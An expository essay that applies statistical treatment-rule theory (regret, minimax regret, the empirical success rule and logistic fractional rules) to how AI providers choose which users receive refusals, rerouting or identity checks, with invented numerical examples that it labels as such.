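# Statistical rules for deciding which users receive AI safety interventions

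## The assignment problem and how regret measures mistakes

A statistical treatment rule is a procedure for deciding who gets an intervention when the decision-maker knows only part of what matters about each person and has limited data on the intervention's effects. Economists developed the theory for job training, medicine and social programmes. A company that offers an AI model to the public faces the same kind of problem. Most of its users are harmless but a few would do damage, and the company must decide whom to restrict using only a few facts about each account.

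The company can refuse a request, answer it with a weaker model, ask for proof of identity or age, or watch the account more closely. Each of these is an *intervention*, which corresponds to a "treatment" in the statistical papers. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes refusal training, rerouting suspicious cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model, and an identity check that lets affected users regain access. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions the early rollout of an age prediction model.

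Every intervention has a downside. A refusal leaves a student without an answer, and an identity check takes some of a security researcher's time and privacy. In its written guidance, Anthropic tells its model Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice". So a provider needs a way to score rules that will sometimes restrict people they shouldn't and miss people they should restrict.

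The standard score for a rule is *regret*, the welfare it loses compared with the decision someone would make if they knew the intervention's true effect. Leonard Savage introduced the idea in 1951, a year after Abraham Wald set out statistical decision theory, and Manski applied it to treatment choice in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004). *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) defines regret as the welfare gap between a policy and the "oracle first-best policy", where the oracle is an imaginary decision-maker who knows every effect.

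### Why the provider decides on few features

The data a provider learns from usually contain more information than its rule can use. The *full features*, X, are everything on record about an account before the decision. The *usable features*, W, are the part of X that the rule may use. Accounts with the same W share a profile, and the rule cannot tell them apart even if the rest of X differs. *Leave No One Undermined* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2026) studies this mismatch and gives several reasons for it, all of which also apply to AI.

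Many countries prohibit discrimination based on protected class, and a decision-maker may leave out race or gender for fairness even where no law requires it. Other features are too expensive to collect or arrive too late to use. In the paper's medical example, a doctor has to act on sepsis before the laboratory results come back. A provider has a similar problem when a human reviewer could sort its accounts well but a request needs an answer within seconds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a US export-control order required the company to keep two new models from foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

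Users can fake some features. A user who asks about a piece of malware may claim to be a penetration tester, someone firms pay to attack their own systems. The claim matters a great deal if it is true. But according to Anthropic's guidance, Claude typically cannot verify who it is speaking with, and people sometimes make such claims to get harmful help.

Even without these obstacles, a decision-maker may want a simple rule, and so reduce X to a single number and act on that. A provider does this when it acts on a classifier's risk score, although two accounts with the same score can have little else in common.

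A variable that the rule cannot use at deployment may still be needed in training. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, study variables that influenced past decisions and outcomes and are recorded in the logs, but are missing at deployment. Model builders often delete such variables before training, which can bias the result. Suppose a provider's staff used to read payment histories and ran identity checks mainly on accounts that looked bad. An analyst who drops the payment histories and compares checked with unchecked accounts will find more trouble among the checked ones, and may conclude that checks do harm, when in fact those accounts were worse to begin with. The remedy is to estimate the effect of checks using all the logged variables, X, and then build a rule that uses only the variables available at deployment, W.

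### Effects, rules and the regret formula

Each kind of account x has two *potential outcomes*: average welfare if the provider intervenes, γ₁(x), and average welfare if it does not, γ₀(x). The provider can observe only one of them for any single account. The *treatment effect* is the difference, τ(x) = γ₁(x) − γ₀(x), which is positive when the intervention helps on balance and negative when it hurts. Welfare has to include everyone the decision affects. This makes the AI case different from most of medicine, because the account holder bears the burden of a check while much of the harm it prevents would have happened to strangers.

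Kitagawa and colleagues need two conditions to recover τ(x) from records. First, among accounts with the same full features, receiving the intervention must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. Second, every kind of account must have had some chance of receiving the intervention and some chance of not receiving it, which is called *overlap*. A provider that has always refused a certain type of request has no overlap for that type, so it has no record of what would have happened if it had answered.

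A rule δ(w) sets the fraction of accounts with profile w on which the provider intervenes. An *all-or-nothing rule* (the papers say "singleton rule") sets that fraction to 0 or 1 for every profile. A *fractional rule* sets it strictly between 0 and 1 for at least some profiles, usually by lottery. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, finds it hard to imagine a policymaker who would assign an intervention to a whole population at random. A software company can run random spot checks easily enough, but users might not accept them.

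Kitagawa and colleagues take the welfare of accounts of kind x to be γ₁(x)δ(w) + γ₀(x)(1 − δ(w)), a straight-line mixture of the two outcomes. This assumes that checking one account does not change what a check does to the next. The assumption would fail if, say, users who had been through the check taught others how to pass it. Subtract this welfare from the better of γ₁(x) and γ₀(x), and the result is

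Reg(x, δ) = τ(x) · (1{τ(x) ≥ 0} − δ(w)),

where 1{τ(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 if the effect is zero or positive and 0 otherwise. The indicator is the oracle's decision.

If the intervention would help a given kind of account, the oracle intervenes on all accounts of that kind. A rule that intervenes on only a fraction δ of them has regret τ(1 − δ), which is missed harm. If the intervention would hurt, the oracle intervenes on none of them, and a rule that intervenes on a fraction δ has regret |τ|δ, which is needless burden. Both are positive losses in the same unit, so the provider can add them up.

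Opocher suggests reading regret as the compensation a decision-maker would owe if it had to pay back the full size of the effect it got wrong in every wrong decision. In the AI setting, some of that money would go to users who were checked unnecessarily, and the rest to the victims of users who should have been checked but weren't.

Aleksey Tetenov (2012), whose work Opocher reviews, separates the two losses. He calls the loss from adopting a harmful intervention Type I regret and the loss from rejecting a helpful one Type II regret, and he lets the planner weight their worst cases differently. In a model with normally distributed estimates, adopting an intervention only when a one-sided test at the 5% level finds a benefit amounts to weighting Type I regret about 102 times as heavily as Type II. At the 1% level, the ratio is about 970. A safety team that waits for a significant result before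 it checks anybody is therefore giving far more weight to burdening users needlessly than to missing a helpful intervention, probably without meaning to.

### A constructed example: one profile, two kinds of account

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider is considering an identity check for accounts that share one visible profile. Of these accounts, 20% are risky and 80% are legitimate. Reviewers once sorted a sample of them by reading account histories, but that is far too slow for daily use, so the distinction is part of X but not W. A check has an effect of +3 on a risky account and −1 on a legitimate one. The average effect is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

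| Rule | Regret, risky accounts | Regret, legitimate accounts | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Check half, by lottery | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Check everybody | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

*Mean regret* here is an average over kinds of account, weighted by how common they are. If the provider checks none of 100 accounts, it makes 20 mistakes and owes 3 units of compensation for each, or 60 in total. If it checks all of them, it makes 80 mistakes and owes 1 unit for each, or 80 in total. When it checks a fraction δ of accounts, mean regret is 0.6 + 0.2δ. This rises with δ, so a provider that wants the lowest mean regret checks nobody.

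Kitagawa and colleagues prove the general version. A provider that minimises mean regret intervenes on everyone in a profile if the average effect there is positive, on no one if it is negative, and on any share if it is exactly zero. Maximising average welfare leads to the same rule, because the oracle's welfare does not depend on δ. A provider that is *regret-averse*, meaning that it raises each kind's regret to a power α greater than 1 before averaging, would check a fraction of the accounts instead.

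Suppose that 4% of risky accounts would go on to cause a harm that the check would stop, that the provider values this harm at 100 units, and that the check burdens every user by 1 unit. The effect on risky accounts is then 0.04 × 100 − 1 = +3. If the provider instead values the same harm at 150, the effect on risky accounts becomes +5 and the average effect becomes +0.2. Mean regret is then 1.0 if the provider checks nobody and 0.8 if it checks everybody, so checking everybody becomes the better policy even though no fact about any user has changed. The two policies have equal regret when the effect on risky accounts is +4, because legitimate accounts outnumber risky ones four to one.

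The 4% can be estimated from data, but no statistical method can determine the 100, which is the number of annoyed programmers considered acceptable to prevent one attack. Anthropic's guidance for Claude lists relevant considerations, including how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether the information is freely available anyway, in which case a refusal prevents little harm. Providers set this rate in practice, whether or not they write it down. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were likely benign, accepting that this would frustrate those users in order to miss fewer harmful requests.

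### Three reasons why the right decision stays uncertain

In the example, the provider knew the effects exactly and lacked only a way to tell the two kinds of account apart. Real providers know less. It helps to distinguish the sources of their ignorance because each has a different remedy. Each can also make a lottery the best rule under some criteria, but for different reasons.

One source is the finite sample. Suppose the provider runs a trial on this profile, randomly assigning 400 accounts to identity checks and another 400 to none. If the welfare outcome of a single account has a standard deviation of 3 (another invented figure), the estimated average effect has a standard error of about 0.21, slightly larger than the size of the true effect, −0.2. About 17 such trials in 100 would produce a positive estimate and lead the provider to check everybody. Each of those errors adds 0.2 to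 mean regret. Averaged over possible trials as well as kinds of account, mean regret rises from 0.6 to roughly 0.63. With 40,000 accounts in each group, the difference almost disappears.

Mean regret, averaged over possible trials, measures how well a procedure performs. As Opocher points out, it does not measure how good the recommendation from one particular trial is. The provider also cannot compute it in advance, because it depends on effects that the provider does not yet know. The usual solution is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case mean regret across all the situations that the provider considers possible.

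Other questions stay open however large the sample grows. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) takes this distinction from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated statistical problems, which diminish as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. Economists speak of *partial identification* when even an unlimited supply of the data would only narrow an effect to a range.

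AI providers should expect a good deal of uncertainty that more data of the same kind cannot remove. If a user whom the check turns away goes to another company, the harm disappears from the first provider's logs, and the provider cannot tell from them whether it was prevented or only moved. If the provider values the harm at 150 units and anywhere from none to a third of it moves elsewhere, the check on a risky account is worth between +3 and +5, and the average effect is between −0.2 and +0.2. Data from a million more accounts of the same kind would not show whether that average is positive or negative.

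An alternative to using regret is to maximise welfare in the worst case. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that, in a general class of such problems, a planner who follows this criterion does best by ignoring all the data. This is a serious drawback for anyone who has run a trial.

The remaining source of regret, already present in the example, is hidden differences among accounts with the same profile. Even if the provider knows exactly that 20% of the accounts are risky and that the effects are +3 and −1, it cannot tell which accounts are risky, so no rule based on W alone gets mean regret below 0.6. Kim and colleagues, who study sequences of decisions over time, define the same quantity as the value of the best rule using the full features minus the value of the best rule using only the usable ones. They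 call it irreducible because better learning does not lower it.

A rule of thumb is to acquire a new usable feature when its estimated gain, computed on data held back from the learning step, exceeds the cost of collecting it. In the example, a perfect sign of risk would be worth up to 0.6 per account. A cruder sign that flags half of the risky accounts and 5% of the legitimate ones would be worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.26 per account if the company checks only the flagged accounts. It would be worth collecting at a cost of 0.1 per account, but not at 0.3.

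The loss of 0.6 appears only because regret compares the decision for each kind of account with the best decision for that kind. Kitagawa and colleagues consider measuring regret against the best single decision for the whole profile instead, and reject it. Checking nobody would then have zero regret, since it is the best decision for the profile on average, and the harm from unchecked risky accounts would not be counted.

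Finer profiles also require more data. Opocher distinguishes the *approximation error* of a coarse profile, which is the welfare lost by grouping unlike accounts together, from the *estimation error* that comes from learning the rule on a limited sample. Splitting a profile lowers the approximation error but leaves fewer observations in each part. Manski noted in 2004 that a planner who knew the whole population would condition on every available feature. For a planner with only a sample, he derived a sample size above which using more features is certain to be better by minimax regret. Below that size, the finer profile may still be better, but his bound does not guarantee it.

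## Theorems on average regret and all-or-nothing rules

For a provider that scores rules by mean regret, the rule from classical theory is to run a trial, estimate the intervention's average effect, and intervene on everyone in the profile if the estimate is positive and on no one if it isn't. Most of the theoretical work is showing why no more elaborate rule does better, and under what assumptions.

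In Wald's theory, a decision rule is a plan, fixed before the data arrive, that assigns an action to every possible trial result. Wald scored a plan by its expected loss across all the samples the trial might produce. In *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules Using Hypothesis Tests*, Manski and Tetenov (2014) break the procedure into three steps. The planner first lists the states of the world it considers possible. It then discards any *inadmissible* rule, meaning one for which some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Finally, it chooses among the remaining rules by some criterion, such as the best worst case.

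When the only choice is to intervene or not, expected regret has a simple form. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, writes it as the probability of a wrong decision times the size of the loss when the decision is wrong. In the identity-check trial, with a 17% chance of error and a true average effect of −0.2, it is about 0.035. This leaves out the unavoidable loss of 0.6, which is the same for every rule based on W. (All the AI figures below are invented too.)

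Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, recount Savage's 1954 argument for why a group whose members hold different beliefs might accept a worst-case criterion when they must agree on a rule in advance. Each member expects some loss from a rule, judged by their own beliefs. If the group contains every possible opinion, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss also minimizes the largest expected loss of any member. The same argument works for regret. Savage thought a group might accept such a rule if that largest expected loss was small, but he did not argue that every group should. A safety team and a growth team that disagree about identity checks could settle on a rule this way, but they would have to commit to it before seeing the results, because someone who started with a strong opposite belief will want to back out afterward.

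### Why worst-case welfare is a poor guide

Wald studied *maximin*, the criterion of maximising worst-case welfare. It can lead a planner to ignore all the data. Suppose the provider knows how accounts turn out without the check and is unsure only about how they turn out with it. The check does harm in some of the states the provider considers possible, and in those states a rule that sometimes checks people does worse than a rule that never does. A maximin provider therefore never checks anybody, whatever the trial finds.

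If the provider is unsure about both outcomes, maximin may give no reason to prefer one rule over another. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, point out that when the worst possible outcome might occur both with and without the intervention, every rule has the same worst-case welfare and is therefore optimal under maximin.

Regret removes this problem because it is zero when outcomes are equally bad under either option. Expected regret is highest when the gap between the options is moderate, because a wrong choice loses little when the gap is small and a trial easily detects a large gap. If the estimate is normally distributed and the provider acts on its sign, expected regret peaks at about 0.17 standard errors, when the true effect is about 0.75 standard errors from zero. With the standard error of 0.21 from the example, the worst-case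 regret is 0.036.

Rules that ignore the trial do much worse. The average effect of a check could range from −1, if all accounts are legitimate, to +3, if all are risky. The worst-case regret is therefore 3 for never checking and 1 for always checking. The best lottery without data checks 75% of accounts and has a worst-case regret of 0.75, about twenty times the worst-case regret with the trial.

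All of this assumes that unlimited data would reveal the effect exactly. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that under severe enough partial identification, every minimax-regret rule sometimes randomises.

### The empirical success rule

Acting on the sign of the estimate is called the *empirical success rule*. Manski (2004) studied a version that gives each feature profile whichever option had the better average result for that profile in the trial. Tetenov (2009) proves in *Measuring Precision of Statistical Inference on Partially Identified Parameters* that, when the estimate is normally distributed with a known standard error, the empirical success rule is the only rule that minimises worst-case regret.

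Real outcomes are rarely normally distributed, but averages of many outcomes nearly are. Hirano and Porter (2006), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*, use this to prove a theorem about large samples. With enough data, any reasonable rule gets the sign of a fixed effect right, so to distinguish between rules they let the true effect shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The problem then reduces to deciding from a single draw from a normal distribution whether its mean is positive. They solve that problem exactly and show that, in the limit, no rule has a smaller worst-case regret than the success rule, provided that the success rule uses the most precise estimate available. The guarantee covers only effects close to zero, but those are the ones that a large trial can still get wrong.

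One analyst can do worse than another even if both act on the sign of their estimate, because a noisier estimate has the wrong sign more often.

### Why a graduated response does not help

Under mean regret, it is a mistake to phase in checks gradually instead of switching from checking nobody to checking everybody when the estimate crosses zero. A cautious provider might prefer to avoid that jump by checking nobody if the estimate is below −0.2, everybody if it is above +0.2, and a steadily rising share in between.

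The reason is a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin. It shows that all-or-nothing rules with a cutoff are *essentially complete*, meaning that for any other rule, some cutoff rule does at least as well in every state. Hirano and Porter give a short proof for normal estimates. For any fractional rule, there is a cutoff rule that intervenes equally often, on average over samples, when the true effect is zero. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the basic result on the most powerful statistical tests, this cutoff rule intervenes at least as often as the fractional rule when the true effect is positive and, by the same reasoning in reverse, no more often when it is negative. Mean regret depends only on how often a rule intervenes in each state, so the cutoff rule's mean regret is never higher than the fractional rule's.

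The cutoff rule corresponding to the graduated rule above has its cutoff at zero. If the true effect is −0.2, the graduated rule checks 21% of accounts on average and the cutoff rule checks 17%, so expected regret is 0.041 for the graduated rule and 0.035 for the cutoff rule. If the true effect is +0.2, the graduated rule checks 79% and the cutoff rule 83%. The two rules have equal expected regret only when the true effect is zero, in which case neither has any regret.

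The proof assumes that higher estimates are relatively more likely when the true effect is higher, which is a mild condition, and that the average is taken over regret itself. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2022) shows that the result fails when the square of regret is averaged instead. Small departures from linear welfare matter less. Manski and Tetenov report that, for yes-or-no outcomes, cutoff rules remain admissible when welfare is a slightly curved function of the success rate, although admissibility is a weaker property than essential completeness.

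### Moving the cutoff

The Karlin–Rubin argument doesn't require the two kinds of mistake to count equally, so a planner who weights Type I regret (from a harmful intervention) and Type II regret (from a missed helpful one) differently still wants an all-or-nothing rule, but with a different cutoff. Tetenov (2009), in *Statistical Treatment Choice Based on Asymmetric Minimax Regret Criteria*, derives exact solutions for normal, yes-or-no and bounded outcomes.

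A provider that counts needless intervention three times as heavily as missed harm should raise the cutoff until the worst Type II regret is three times the worst Type I regret. If the estimate is normally distributed, that cutoff is 0.41 standard errors, which in the identity-check trial is an estimated effect of +0.087. At that cutoff, the worst Type II regret is 0.060, which occurs when the true effect is about +0.19. The worst Type I regret is a third of that, 0.020, and occurs when the true effect is about −0.14.

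A provider that instead weights missed harm three times as heavily gets a cutoff of −0.087, so it would check everybody even if the trial found checks slightly harmful on balance. That might be defensible, but the provider should first make sure that it isn't counting the seriousness of an attack twice, since the treatment effect already includes it through the 100 units assigned to each harm. Armstrong and colleagues describe the extra weight as a stronger dislike of making people worse off than they were under the status quo. On that reading, it is hard to see why missed harm should ever get the larger weight.

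The weights implied by a conventional test also depend heavily on how loss is defined. For a one-sided 5% test, the ratio is 102 to 1 only under regret. If every mistake counts equally, whatever the size of the effect, the ratio is 19 to 1, by a formula in Hirano and Porter. Armstrong and colleagues get 4 to 1 from the usual practice of combining a 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting some minimum effect, which gives no weight to missing smaller effects. The ratio under regret is so large because a 5% test hardly ever leads to adopting an intervention that does much damage, but it often misses a substantial benefit. It misses a true benefit of 1.5 standard errors more than half the time.

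### Finer profiles, smaller samples

The success rule does not determine how finely to divide the accounts. Suppose the provider splits its profile into equal numbers of new and old accounts. The estimate from each half of the trial then has a standard error of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the whole trial.

If a check has an effect of +0.1 on new accounts and −0.5 on old ones, the right policy is to check only the new ones. A single decision for the whole profile then has an expected regret of 0.085, compared with 0.030 for separate decisions. But if the effects are −0.15 and −0.25, nobody should be checked, and separate decisions have a higher expected regret than a single one (0.048 compared with 0.035) because their smaller samples only add mistakes. The average effect is −0.2 in both cases, so the overall result of the trial would not show which case applies.

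Manski therefore compares worst cases. For separate decisions, the worst-case regret is 0.17 × 0.30, or 0.051, however much the two halves differ. For a single decision, it is 0.036 or a quarter of the largest possible gap between the two effects, whichever is larger. The regret reaches a quarter of the gap when the effects are equal and opposite, because any common decision is then wrong for half the accounts. Separate decisions have the lower worst-case regret if the provider thinks the gap could be more than about 0.2, or 0.1 in a trial four times as large.

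These figures rely on the normal approximation. Manski had already compared the two approaches in 1999 using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average of any bounded outcome is likely to be from the true mean. His conditions do not need the normal approximation, which also makes them cautious.

*Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye, 2009) reaches a more extreme conclusion. If the planner puts no limit on how much effects vary between profiles, the exact minimax-regret rule treats every profile separately, no matter how little data each one has. A provider that recorded account age in days would have to decide about 31-day-old accounts without using any data from 30-day-old ones. As the number of profiles grows, most have no observations and the rule ends up ignoring the data, which minimax regret was supposed to prevent. I don't read this as a reason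 to avoid detailed features.

The problem comes from assuming that similar accounts may respond in completely unrelated ways. A provider can drop this assumption by stating how much the effects could plausibly differ between similar accounts.

### Small trials and how to compute the rules

Stoye also works out exact minimax-regret rules for small trials. The success rule is often a good approximation to them, but it differs a lot from them with very few observations or certain trial designs.

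For example, suppose that 80% of accounts turn out well without a check, that the provider knows this, and that it tries the check on one account, which turns out well. The success rule then checks every account, because the observed success rate of 100% is higher than 80%. Its worst-case regret is 0.16, which occurs when the check's true success rate is 40%. The minimax-regret rule checks 56% of accounts after a success and none after a failure, and its worst-case regret is 0.089.

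With ten trial accounts, the best rule checks everybody after nine or ten successes, nobody after seven or fewer, and about 30%, chosen by lottery, after exactly eight. Its worst-case regret is 0.022, compared with 0.027 for a success rule that checks nobody in a tie. The lottery is consistent with Karlin and Rubin's theorem, which allows one at the cutoff when results come in whole numbers. It matters less as the trial grows.

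Researchers usually find such rules by imagining a game. Guggenberger and colleagues, in a January 2026 revision of their paper, describe a planner who picks a rule while an opponent called "nature" picks the true state to make regret as large as possible. The researcher guesses nature's best strategy and confirms that neither side could gain by changing strategy. In the one-account example, nature makes the check's success rate 100% with probability 4/9 and 40% with probability 5/9. After a success, checking and not checking have the same expected regret, so the planner is willing to randomise. The 56% share makes expected regret equal in nature's two states. Proofs often solve the game for yes-or-no outcomes first and then extend the answer to any bounded outcome.

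Guessing works only for fairly simple problems. For harder ones, economists have used an algorithm based on the mathematician Julia Robinson's 1951 work, in which a computer plays the game repeatedly and each side responds to the other's past moves. Manski suggests a less ambitious approach, which is to simulate many trials in each of a grid of possible states, average the welfare that a simple rule achieves in each state, and record the rule's largest regret across the grid. Searching over all possible rules is the hardest part of the computation, and it may be unnecessary if a simple rule's largest regret is small enough.

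Guggenberger and colleagues also find that minimax regret can fail when the planner cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the result for the worst-off tenth of users, instead of the average. In a trial with fixed numbers of treated and untreated people, every rule then has the same worst-case regret, which makes the criterion as uninformative as maximin. A provider that wants to protect its worst-off users therefore can't assume the theorems still hold if it replaces the average with a quantile.

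### More than two options

Providers usually have more than two options. *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* extends the exact two-option rule to any finite number of options under matched assignment. But having more options also raises the best-known objection to minimax regret, which is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others.

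Suppose a provider has no data and must decide how to handle a class of cybersecurity requests. Attackers may be common or rare among the people sending them. Welfare is set to zero if the provider refuses, in either case. Compared with refusing, sending the requests to a weaker model lowers welfare by 4 if attackers are common and raises it by 3 if they are rare. Answering in full lowers welfare by 12 if attackers are common and raises it by 6 if they are rare.

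| Option | Worst regret, two options | Worst regret, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3 | 6 |
| Weaker model | 4 | 4 |
| Answer in full | not available | 12 |

If the provider can only refuse or use the weaker model, it refuses. If it can also answer in full, it switches to the weaker model, although it never answers in full. The new option raises the best achievable welfare in the state where attackers are rare, which increases the regret from refusing. With lotteries the change is smaller but still occurs, as the share of requests that go to the weaker model rises from 3/7 to 6/7.

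Many decision theorists regard this as irrational, since a preference between two options should not depend on a third. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, instead treats such reversals as the behavioural sign of *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty without known probabilities. A provider that knew the probability of each state would never reverse its choice this way, because average regret and average welfare would always rank its options identically. He shows that minimax regret follows from a consistent set of axioms that does not include independence from irrelevant options.

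Maximin welfare keeps that independence but lacks another, because mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, can change how it ranks them. So the reply shows that accepting menu dependence is coherent, but not that a provider should accept it. Menu dependence also gives whoever draws up the menu some influence over the result. In the example, a manager who wanted refusals could get them by ruling out full answers before the analysis began.

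## Theorems on limited data and fractional rules

All-or-nothing rules are best for a provider that cares only about average regret and whose trial, if large enough, would reveal the intervention's effect. If either condition fails, the best rule can be a lottery. (Regret here still leaves out the 0.6 that comes from hidden differences between accounts, and the AI figures are still invented.)

### Squaring regret before averaging it

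Mean regret, averaged over possible trials, can be the same for a rule that loses a little every time and a rule that usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a lot. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa and colleagues therefore apply a curved function to regret before averaging. They mostly use the square, which gives *mean square regret*.

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. For any given true effect, the oracle's welfare is the same in every trial, so regret varies across trials exactly as much as welfare does. Therefore

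mean square regret = (mean regret)² + variance of welfare.

A provider that minimises this sum accepts a lower average in return for a result that depends less on the luck of the sample.

Squaring makes hedging worthwhile because a small regret costs almost nothing once squared. Take an all-or-nothing rule that picks the wrong option in a fraction p of possible trials. Its regret is |τ|, the full size of the effect, in those trials and zero in the others, so its mean square regret is pτ². Now suppose that the provider does the opposite of what the rule recommends for a small share λ of accounts, chosen by lottery. Regret is then λ|τ| when the rule is right and (1 − λ)|τ| when it is wrong. Mean square regret becomes

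τ²(p − 2pλ + λ²),

which is below pτ² whenever λ is less than 2p.

In the identity-check trial, where the true average effect is −0.2, the success rule is wrong about 17% of the time. Doing the opposite for 10% of accounts lowers mean square regret from 0.0069 to 0.0059. But it raises mean regret from 0.035 to 0.048, because the rule is usually right.

The chance of error depends on the true effect, which the provider does not know, so a single λ must work for every possible effect to dominate the original rule. Such a λ exists if effects are bounded. Even the largest effect then leaves some chance of error, and any λ below twice that chance improves on the original rule for every effect except zero, where neither rule has any regret. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that every cutoff rule is inadmissible in this sense when regret is raised to any power above 1 and the estimate follows a normal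 distribution or another in the same statistical family. The same cutoff rules are admissible under mean regret.

### The logistic rule

Knowing that a hedge helps does not tell the provider how much to hedge. For normally distributed estimates, the rule with the smallest worst-case mean square regret is to intervene on the share

exp(2τ*y) / (1 + exp(2τ*y)),

where y is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and τ* is a constant, about 1.23. The share is one half when the estimate is zero. It approaches 0 or 1 as the estimate moves away from zero, but never reaches either.

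The derivation uses the same kind of game against nature as the exact rules for small trials. Nature's best strategy is to set the true effect to +1.23 or −1.23 standard errors with equal probability. After seeing the estimate, the planner computes the probability q that the effect is positive. Intervening on a share δ of users then gives an expected squared regret proportional to q(1 − δ)² + (1 − q)δ², which is smallest when δ = q. Bayes' theorem gives the formula above for q. Squaring gives large losses more weight, so the worst-case effects are further from zero than under mean regret, where they are 0.75 standard errors from zero.

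Kitagawa and colleagues illustrate the rule with an intervention whose outcome is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and doing nothing gives everyone zero. A trial produces 100 successes and 99 failures. The average outcome is about 0.005 with a standard error of 0.071, so their ratio, y, is about 0.07. The success rule treats everybody, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. The logistic rule treats 54% with the original result and 46% with the changed one.

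In the identity-check trial, an estimate of −0.2 is 0.94 standard errors below zero, and the logistic rule checks 9% of accounts. With 40,000 accounts in each group, the same estimate would be more than nine standard errors below zero, and the rule would check almost none. This kind of lottery disappears as the provider collects more data.

### What the hedge costs

In another of their examples, the planner sees a single observation from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the status quo is again worth zero. The right decision is to treat everybody. The success rule does so unless the observation is negative, which happens 16% of the time.

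| | Success rule | Logistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Mean square regret | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Chance of regret above 0.95 | 16% | 1.4% |

The logistic rule almost eliminates the chance of a near-total loss, but its mean regret is about 30% higher because it leaves some people untreated even when the evidence correctly favors treatment, as it does in most trials.

Kitagawa and colleagues also express the advantage in terms of sample size. To guarantee the same worst-case mean square regret as the logistic rule, the success rule needs nearly 40% more observations, and a one-sided 5% test needs about twelve times as many. But these comparisons use the criterion that the logistic rule was built to minimise. The success rule does better on worst-case mean regret, at about 0.17 standard errors compared with 0.21 for the logistic rule, which would need about 50% more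 observations to match the success rule.

The appropriate criterion depends partly on how many such decisions the provider makes. Suppose it faces several decisions like the one in the table, each with its own independent trial, and cares about the square of its total regret. The variance of total regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the squared mean grows with the square of that number. With four decisions, the success rule already has the lower mean squared total regret. The argument for the logistic rule is therefore strongest for a single large decision, such as whether to require identity checks across a whole country. A provider that sets hundreds of small rules a year gets most of the same protection by spreading its risk over many rules.

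### Thompson sampling and Hayashi's axioms

The logistic rule treats people in proportion to the probability that treatment is better. William Thompson proposed this *probability matching* in 1933, and it is now a standard method, called Thompson sampling, for decision-makers who learn as they act. A website might use it to choose between two page designs, because giving some visitors the design that looks worse shows whether it is worse. In the problem that Kitagawa and colleagues study, the planner decides once and learns nothing afterwards, so their result justifies probability matching without relying on the benefits of exploration. A provider that does plan to revise its rule also gets data for the revision, because a lottery preserves overlap between treated and untreated users.

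The match is exact only for nature's two-point prior. If a planner initially considers all effects equally plausible and minimises mean square regret, the fraction treated should be closer to 0 or 1 than under probability matching. This is because squaring regret gives large effects more weight, and when the estimate is positive, the large effects that remain plausible are mostly positive.

| Estimate, in standard errors | Probability matching, flat prior | Logistic rule | Lowest mean square regret, flat prior |
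|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 0.84 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 1.64 | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The second column is also one minus the p-value of a one-sided test. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that researchers report the logistic share, as an alternative to the p-value, to show how strongly the data favour the intervention. A provider could report the share for this purpose even if it would never run a lottery.

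In 2008, the economist Takashi Hayashi gave a foundation for squaring regret, using a set of axioms about choice under uncertainty. Anyone whose choices satisfy the axioms acts as if minimising some aggregate of the regrets in different states of the world. Regret aversion, which raises regret to a power α above 1, is one such case, and mean square regret has α = 2.

Hayashi's axioms fit statistical regret imperfectly. They concern choices made without sample data, and they measure regret against available options, whereas statistical regret is measured against an oracle that nobody can consult. Kitagawa and colleagues point out both differences but don't resolve them. The axioms also allow a range of powers, so they show that a regret-averse provider can be consistent but give no reason to prefer a power of 2 to one of 1.5 or 3. Regret aversion here applies to differences between possible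 trials, not between kinds of user.

### When more data cannot settle the sign

Under partial identification, fractional rules can be optimal even for a provider that cares only about mean regret. Suppose that it has unlimited data but knows only that the average effect of a check lies somewhere between −L and U, where L and U are both positive. If it checks a share δ of accounts, its regret is U(1 − δ) when the effect is U, because some accounts go unchecked, and Lδ when the effect is −L. Every effect in between gives a smaller regret than one of these. Checking more accounts lowers the regret at U and raises it at −L, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

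U(1 − δ) = Lδ, which gives δ = U/(U + L).

The worst-case regret is then UL/(U + L). This is less than the smaller of U and L, which is the best an all-or-nothing rule can guarantee.

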